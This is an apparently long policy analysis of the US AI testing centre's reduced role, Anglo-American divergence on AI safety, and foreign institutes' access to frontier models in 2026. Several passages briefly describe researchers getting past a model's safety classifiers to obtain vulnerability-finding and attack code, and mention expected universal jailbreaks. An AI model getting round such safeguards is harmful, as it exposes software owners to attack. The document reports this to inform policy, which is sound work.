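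In March, CAISI also began a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It worked on evaluation methods with the agency that buys goods and services for the federal government, started an initiative on AI agent standards, and asked for public comment on draft practices for automated tests.

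The government then made much less of CAISI's work public. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section on the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. In August members of Congress began to ask why. AP found in November that publication had not resumed. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in mid-2026 that testing continued.

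The AI companies' own documents are one of the few remaining sources for CAISI's results. In the papers that accompanied GPT-5.6 and the Mythos and Fable models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, according to Transformer. The American tests may have been weaker. CAISI may also have reported its findings only to the government, perhaps because they were classified, or the companies may have chosen not to mention them. Without the reports, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

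The new federal framework is just as hard to examine. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework under the June order, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court and obtained 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who received the records from the group, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

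Secret tests can still make a model safer, because the developer can fix faults that testers report privately, but they are much less useful to everyone else. A foreign ministry that used to read American assessments now has to rely on the developer or another institute. British officials may still see some of the results, because CAISI has a memorandum with UK AISI on sharing research and tests.

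### Closer to the White House

An institute can test models well and still have little influence over what the government does next. In June 2026 CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to it under an export directive, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer reports that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision, and that the evaluations apparently had little influence on it. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and nobody in the government or the companies was legally required to listen to it.

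The White House has since become more involved in running the centre. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters took both details from the news site The Information, which cited one unnamed official at the White House and another at the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told AP, also anonymously, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is, and neither establishes whether the three officials have moved. Both describe closer White House oversight of the centre, and the official who described the plan to The Information was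 defending it.

Critics quoted by AP fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that a tiny office within the Commerce Department has little to lose, and that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. The events of June give some support to the second view, because people with access to the president decided what happened to Anthropic's models. But testers' advice is useful only if they can report findings that officials don't want to hear. If CAISSI's staff answer to the same people who decide whether a model may go on sale, and the reports stay secret, outsiders won't know when staff have changed their advice to suit the decision.

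On 4 October 2026 Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body that reports to him and his chief of staff and coordinates the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the other leaders named that day came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times. None came from CAISSI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief showed a push to treat model safety as a national security issue, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion.

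Meanwhile, AI companies have taken on more of the safety checking themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the White House presented an AI executive order and a voluntary accord with the industry on 29 September, and that Vance praised cooperation with AI companies as better than regulating them. Under the accord, independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies try to prevent their systems from breaking into other systems.

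Administration officials met the AI accord's signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

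These promises are more specific than the ones the companies made in September, and external audits could add testing capacity in the United States. But the auditors will depend on the companies they audit for fees and access. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing would still have if the largest companies run their own evaluations and hire outside firms for the rest.

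### The administration's case

The administration mainly argues that the old approach would have slowed an industry in which the United States leads. It says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. If that is true, a safety body that delays American models could leave a less careful country in charge. In the June 2026 order, Trump said he had removed bureaucratic constraints on developers, but he acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The government still restricted some of the most capable American models that summer.

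There is also a practical case for putting security agencies in charge. They have classified knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons that a standards agency lacks. Secrecy can also be useful, because publishing the exact threshold of a cyber test could help a developer tune a model to stay below it. A White House official told The Information that, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This is plausible, given how many officials fought over Anthropic's models.

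These arguments justify a narrower mandate and some secrecy, but they do not explain why Burns was removed after four days or why the government stopped publishing even summaries that reveal no dangerous detail. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his scientific advisers.

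### What the centre lost

| Input | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | AI safety research, testing and guidance, with no statute | Mainly national security, still with no statute; the NSA's director decides which models get special scrutiny |
| Money | $10 million a year | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | Permanent director until February 2025 | Acting director, an unknown number of departures |
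| Computing power | No public figure | No public figure |
| Model access | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well |

The centre lost its permanent leadership and part of its mandate, but it kept its funding and by May 2026 had access to more developers than before. It also stopped publishing, which was probably the most serious loss for people outside the American government. The table does not include this change because publication is an output.

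The new mandate and the dismissal of Burns were both political shocks. The administration needed no vote in Congress for either, which supports the premise that such shocks can happen quickly. The claim that they can destroy a country's capacity has much less support. Even if Trump had closed the centre, he would have removed a body with a budget of $10 million to $15 million, while independent groups such as METR and the much larger safety teams at the companies could have carried on. To destroy most of the American capacity, a government would also have to act against the developers or stop them from working with outside testers.

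An institute abroad would therefore have to protect against a less visible failure than closure, in which an American body keeps testing models but tells the public nothing. To replace the missing reports, the institute would need access to the same American models and a government willing to publish its own reports.

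## Whether democracies turn away from AI safety at the same time

An institute abroad can make up for lost American work only if its own government still wants that work done. That support looked doubtful in 2025, when Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February, the United States did the same in June, and the international group of institutes followed in December. But names are a poor guide to what institutes can do, and British and American policy moved apart in 2026.

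### The common movement of 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris closed in February 2025 with a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Sixty-one countries, including China and India, signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said the government would only sign up to initiatives in the national interest.

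The refusal to sign in Paris is weak evidence of a turn against safety. The signatories agreed that AI should be safe and secure, but much of the text was about other things, such as the digital divide, concentrated markets and sustainability. A government could reject it because its demands were excessive or because it included too little about the gravest dangers. Democracies were also divided in Paris, as Australia, Canada, France and Japan, all members of the International Network, signed.

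The summits' themes are better evidence. The meetings at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 were mainly about risks and joint research. In Paris, politicians and executives complained about red tape and committed hundreds of billions to AI infrastructure. India called the next meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The Group of Seven shifted the same way in June 2025. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes how the group's leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity and planned to speed up the use of AI by governments and small firms. The paper also mentions that, while leaders were saying little about safety, Britain and Canada made a bilateral agreement that included a partnership between their institutes.

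Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it would gain a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

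It is unclear how much work left the institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. A minister has reason to play down a change, but the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had focused on security from the start.

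The institute would still study the most serious risks, including whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The American mandate of June 2025 has a similar emphasis on national security but less clearly includes research on human control.

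Britain did become more cautious about regulation. Before the institute was renamed, the government had promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful systems and a stronger role for the institute, according to a statement published by the UK Parliament. Kyle mentioned neither promise in his speech, his letter or his written statement, and he told his audience in Munich that the institute's tests were not a barrier to market access. He added that Britain would share results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. This would have made the institute less useful as a replacement for unpublished American reports, but the institute has kept publishing some of its findings.

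The International Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It does not mention an American request, though dropping "safety" from the name presumably made it easier for the United States to remain a member. All ten members stayed, and testing was still their common task.

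### How one government's choice can affect another's

Political scientists have studied earlier waves in which many governments adopted similar policies within a few years. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett examine the spread of free-market policies and democracy in the late twentieth century. They use the term "policy diffusion" when governments' choices depend systematically on other governments' earlier choices.

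Researchers distinguish four mechanisms of policy diffusion, the spread of policies between countries. In coercion, a powerful country or organisation changes a weaker government's incentives. In competition, governments adopt a policy to avoid losing investment or exports to a rival. In learning, they change their minds after seeing how a policy worked elsewhere. In emulation, they copy what respected countries or experts consider proper, whether or not there is evidence that it works. Diffusion differs from a shared cause, where governments make the same choice independently because the same event affected them all.

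These explanations call for different precautions in placing an institute. If American pressure is the problem, a country that depends less on American trade is safer. If governments are all responding to the same technology or rival, a body that does not rely on any government may be a better choice.

Competition for investment is easy to see in the British case. On the day it renamed the institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and research, and said it wanted more agreements with leading AI companies. It presented the renaming and the agreement as parts of one plan for economic growth. This fits the competition mechanism but does not prove that the government changed the name to please investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the same announcement to keep working with the institute, so the agreement did not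 require Britain to stop testing.

Rivalry with China is a shared cause of democracies turning away from AI safety. Kyle cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had just surprised the industry, and said that democracies must keep their lead in AI. Vance criticised cooperation with China at the Paris summit the same week. But this rivalry can also give governments a reason to test more. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in examining models from any country, and a few months later the US government told its own centre to examine Chinese ones.

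The same companies also lobby many governments. In September 2026 the United States hosted a meeting on innovation for the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that American officials and executives held up their country's light regulation as a model and contrasted it with the European Union's approach. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took part by video, and the next day's programme included the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic. The companies had access to ministers from many countries at once and joined the American government in trying to persuade them, but this is not evidence that any minister changed a policy as a result.

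The United States has already put pressure on other governments over technology policy. In Paris, Vance warned that it would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada gave in and withdrew the tax within days. But a safety institute is different from a tax on technology companies, and a government might give up the tax to keep the institute.

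Washington has since put direct pressure on other countries over AI. Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Canada had given way on a tax, but it was therefore prepared to disagree about AI, at least in a forum that cannot compel anyone. The American government can put more direct pressure on foreign testers by restricting their access to models. In 2026 it asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, until British lobbying led it to relent, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

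Elections explain the American change, which began on Trump's first day in office, better than the British one. The same Labour government that promised binding rules after winning the 2024 election later renamed the institute. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, is also from Labour, so British policy shifted in both directions without a change of governing party.

Trump's election could still have influenced Britain. Kyle renamed the institute 25 days after the inauguration, which is consistent with a government trying to stay close to a new president, though not with simple imitation of the American institute, which was not renamed until four months later. Kyle cited national security and public expectations of the institute, and it is unclear from the public record whether Washington's preferences also mattered.

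### Britain and the United States move apart

The two governments first took visibly different positions at the G20. The American delegation stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and declined to join a declaration supporting "human-centered" AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The declaration was mainly about economic development, so a government's position on it is weak evidence of whether that government supports testing dangerous models.

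Burnham's plan is closer to the work of the institutes. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles for each country to put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

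On 30 November Burnham gave Parliament's Liaison Committee more detail. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- People can control AI systems, notice when something is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

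The British institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The government had also set aside another £500 million for a package that includes frontier testing and cyber defence. Britain was expanding this work while the American centre had a flat budget and no permanent director. Spreading institutions across countries is meant to produce this result, although one example does not establish that it would happen again.

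Trump, by contrast, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His government opposes new bodies abroad, but in September it was still debating an AI regulator at home, modelled on the industry-run body that supervises American stockbrokers, Curi reported. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed the idea.

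Trump is due to close the American G20 presidency at a summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Britain will host the next summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Portfolio's *Nem hívja meg Amerika az IMF és a Világbank vezetőit a globális csúcsra* (2026). Expectations for Miami were low in early December. The programme was not expected to include a separate session on technology, and British officials planned to promote the four guardrails privately, according to a Politico analysis summarised by enikos.gr.

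The same analysis gives reasons to doubt the plan. Burnham's team worked on the four guardrails over the weekend before the hearing, and a Labour member of parliament called the British approach chaotic. Some people in the government want to begin with technical standards that companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

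On 4 December King Charles held a reception at Buckingham Palace, where he presented ten principles for AI developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. One principle is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, but they do not prescribe a system of regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The principles add little to testing capacity, but the guest list shows that companies that had appeared at the American meeting in Chapel Hill were also willing to support a more cautious message in London. If these companies do influence governments, they could push several at once towards caution as well as away from it.

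Geographic diversification depends on Britain keeping its institute running when the US government loses interest, which Britain has done so far. It does not depend on the Manchester Compact succeeding, and a single global standard could even bring back the brittleness that Cihon and colleagues saw in central bodies.

### Whether alarm spreads too

Worry about losing control of AI had also risen sharply in Europe and elsewhere by September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would ask AI companies to consider slowing down, according to reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή για να μην ξεφύγει*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Later that autumn, AI-assisted cyberattacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, The Jakarta Post reported.

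Some of this alarm rests on thin evidence. Burnham said Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A rise in reports can reflect greater attention as well as more attacks. The British institute used the words "highly uncertain" when it warned that AI could outpace human oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

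Governments responded to the alarm differently. Von der Leyen talked about slowing development and Burnham proposed international standards, while Trump rejected calls for stricter federal oversight and relied on a voluntary accord with the companies. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, because it shows governments can follow the same news and still choose different policies.

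Safety institutes are in less danger when governments all become alarmed about AI than when they all lose interest, but shared alarm still causes problems. Governments that expand their institutes at the same time will compete for the same few testers. A wave of cyberattacks may also lead them all to concentrate on cyber tests and neglect other dangers.

Political attention may also fade everywhere at once if a year passes without a serious incident. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July, and one official told Politico that Burnham had cared little about AI when he took office. But Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary, said the government had discussed making AI central to its G20 presidency before Burnham arrived. British support therefore seems to depend on more than Burnham's recent interest in the issue.

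### Why two years cannot give a reliable correlation

The variance formula for diversification requires a value for the correlation ρ. Estimating ρ from annual scores of each government's support for safety work takes more than two years of scores. With only two, any two countries whose scores both change will have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line always passes through two points.

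Quarterly scores would give eight observations over two years, still far too few. Suppose the measured correlation between British and American scores is 0.5. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent observations. Here z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.447. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.32 to 0.89. The data would be compatible both with two governments that provide a useful hedge against each other's reversals and with two that almost always move together.

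| Quarterly observations | Years | 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | −0.32 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that each quarter is independent of the last, but a government that changes a mandate usually keeps the new one for years. If the correlation between one quarter's score and the next is 0.7 in both countries, a standard adjustment multiplies the number of observations by (1 − 0.7²)/(1 + 0.7²), or about 0.34. Eight quarters then count as fewer than three independent observations, and the formula for the standard error no longer works.

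Adding countries to the comparison provides less evidence than it seems to. The ten members of the International Network form 45 pairs, but one American decision can affect all ten members, so the pairs are not 45 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers who compare societies call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out that societies may share a custom because one borrowed it from another.

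The scores would also be open to dispute. A researcher would find that Britain and the United States moved together in 2025 by counting the word "safety" in official names, but that they were moving apart by the end of 2026 by counting money and published tests. The second measure is more relevant to protection against a political shock, because an institute can work under any name but needs staff and models.

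A planner can still make some decisions without knowing ρ. In the earlier example of a task that needs 25 units of capacity, two sites are more likely than one to complete it unless they always fail together. The British and American institutes have not followed that pattern so far.

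## Whether institutes outside the United States can get access to American models

Britain has kept funding its institute, but most of the models the institute wants to test belong to American companies. The third premise of the argument for spreading institutions is that institutes in other countries can work without inputs from a government that has turned against them. Model access is the hardest of these inputs to replace. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Washington relented both times, but the British institute had no legal means of forcing it to.

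### What each kind of access allows

The simplest way to test a model is through its public interface, the service that any customer can use, but this can reveal little. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models in the June dispute, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for general release, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic redirects blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless.

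A tester with access only to Fable would learn a lot about the classifiers, but much less about what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them. Some of the answers would come from Opus. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which is awkward for government testers whose questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

Testers can learn more from a version of the model with weakened safeguards, the developer's internal records, or the model's weights (its parameters).

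| Kind of access | What testers can examine | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get, and how easily they can get round the safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| Version with few or no safeguards | The most the model can do, for example in a simulated attack on a network | How the developer trained it |
| Internal information | Whether the developer's safety claims match its records, and whether test questions were in the training data | Anything the developer leaves out |
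| Weights | The model's internal calculations, and its behaviour after further training | Classifiers and monitoring that the company runs separately |

Developers and governments have not agreed on how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define the term, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. RUSI also warns against treating access before release as a mark of quality, because pre-release tests are limited and developers admit that many are only stand-ins for real dangers. An institute that gets a model a month after its release can still do useful work, though it can no longer influence the release.

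### The June export ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, after the British institute had examined both. A week later, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also named the institute among those that had tested Fable's safeguards.

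On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the wording that RUSI quotes contains no exception for allied governments. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control to target specific AI models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

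The government gave its reasons only in general terms. Lutnick's letter, as RUSI quotes it, referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter had no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

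Officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic says officials never told it why. According to AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*, the news site Semafor reported that a China-linked group's possible access to Mythos also contributed to the ban, but the White House has not confirmed this.

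Anthropic mainly argued that the Amazon method gave attackers nothing new. It said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same attack code. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The government could still reasonably worry that one successful bypass meant there were others. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

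OpenAI was treated differently at first. On 22 June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8 per cent. While foreigners were still barred from Mythos, OpenAI expanded its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

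The contrast suggests that a company's relations with the administration may affect foreign access as much as its model's abilities do, although one benchmark cannot show which of two models is more dangerous. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier that year. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), by the end of June OpenAI was also limiting its newest models, the GPT-5.6 series, to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

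### How the government lifted the ban

Lutnick eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but he did not mention any change for Fable in his letter, Fortune (2026) reported. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief put the group at roughly 100 vetted partners and quoted Lutnick as reserving the right to reconsider. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House.

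On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). One reason he gave in the letter, which Reuters saw, was that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reported. Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos. But the British institute had a version without safety filters by 25 July, when it began a series of cyber tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

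The ban did limited damage to British testing because it lasted 18 days and came after the institute's pre-release work on both models. The settlement that ended it may matter more. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with the tests, and a large amount of computing power. It announced nothing comparable for foreign institutes, so the settlement strengthened the American government's position as the first outside tester.

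A future ban could also be easier to impose. The June ban cut off American customers too, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. This gave both sides a reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. If they build such controls, the government could bar foreign testers without disrupting service for American customers.

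### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The newspaper also reported that comparable American organisations got access.

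The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In the letter, which The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes, the institute said Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The institute also stressed that it was in daily contact with Anthropic and other companies.

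Anthropic said much the same in its own announcement, limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and saying it was coordinating with the government to widen access at home and abroad. It had used almost the same words about Mythos 5 in June, when it needed official approval. This time it did not say whether the government had asked for the restriction. According to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the company gave the British institute no explanation.

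At first this could be read as one company's decision. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Much stronger evidence of a government policy came two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

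The American official's reasons were that the companies were American and that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models. The second reason has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws quickly may find them in government networks, and every organisation that receives the model early is another place from which it could leak. But this justifies a short delay better than it justifies keeping British testers out until after release, when customers are already exposed to any fault the testers find.

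The official also claimed that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. But the British institute received Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra before release, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless American agencies had finished with them first. The published accounts also disagree about how firm the instruction was. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) wrote that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing models and that this had prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, whereas Politico's sources described a request. None of the officials has published a document that would settle the question.

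British officials feared the start of a wider protectionist turn among American developers, according to the Financial Times. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that they also worried that only Washington would review frontier models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought the worry was justified and called any British strategy that relied on the British safety institute for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testers as trying to govern American technology. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a loss for safety as well as for British influence, since he considers the British institute more capable overall than its American counterpart.

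### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The strongest public evidence came the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that the government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release.

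Narayan credited talks at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, while The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. He chose the word "retain" carefully. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

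The only new model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his naming a Google model is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing. The Telegraph, however, reported that the reversal covered all three companies. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models, but he also told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology cannot assume any arrangement will last.

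If Mythos 5.1 stayed closed to foreigners until the Telegraph's report, the newest Mythos model was off limits to them for at least 58 of the 124 days between 9 June and 11 October. The British institute could still do much of its work, including work on Astra and the older Mythos 5, so this figure, which covers only one source of models, overstates the loss to British testing as a whole. But the institute could not count on having a particular model when the results would have been most useful.

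### Whether a legal right to access would help

The EU, unlike Britain, can demand access by law. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

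However, the EU got access to Mythos in 2026 through negotiation. Anthropic offered it the model in early June after weeks of talks, but the offer ended within days because of the export directive, according to Chatham House. In September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it still lacked Mythos 5.1, The Next Web reported. The new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but they belong to the Commission, not to ENISA, so ENISA's access is poor evidence that the powers work.

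They also have a disadvantage. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to open their models to the Commission's AI Office because it is a regulator. A company that shows the British institute a fault may get advice on how to repair it, but showing the AI Office the same fault may also lead to a fine.

*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer blocks in the EU, even if someone uses that model to attack European computers. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The EU's right to access models is therefore weakest before release, and for models such as Mythos 5.1 that a developer offers only to Americans.

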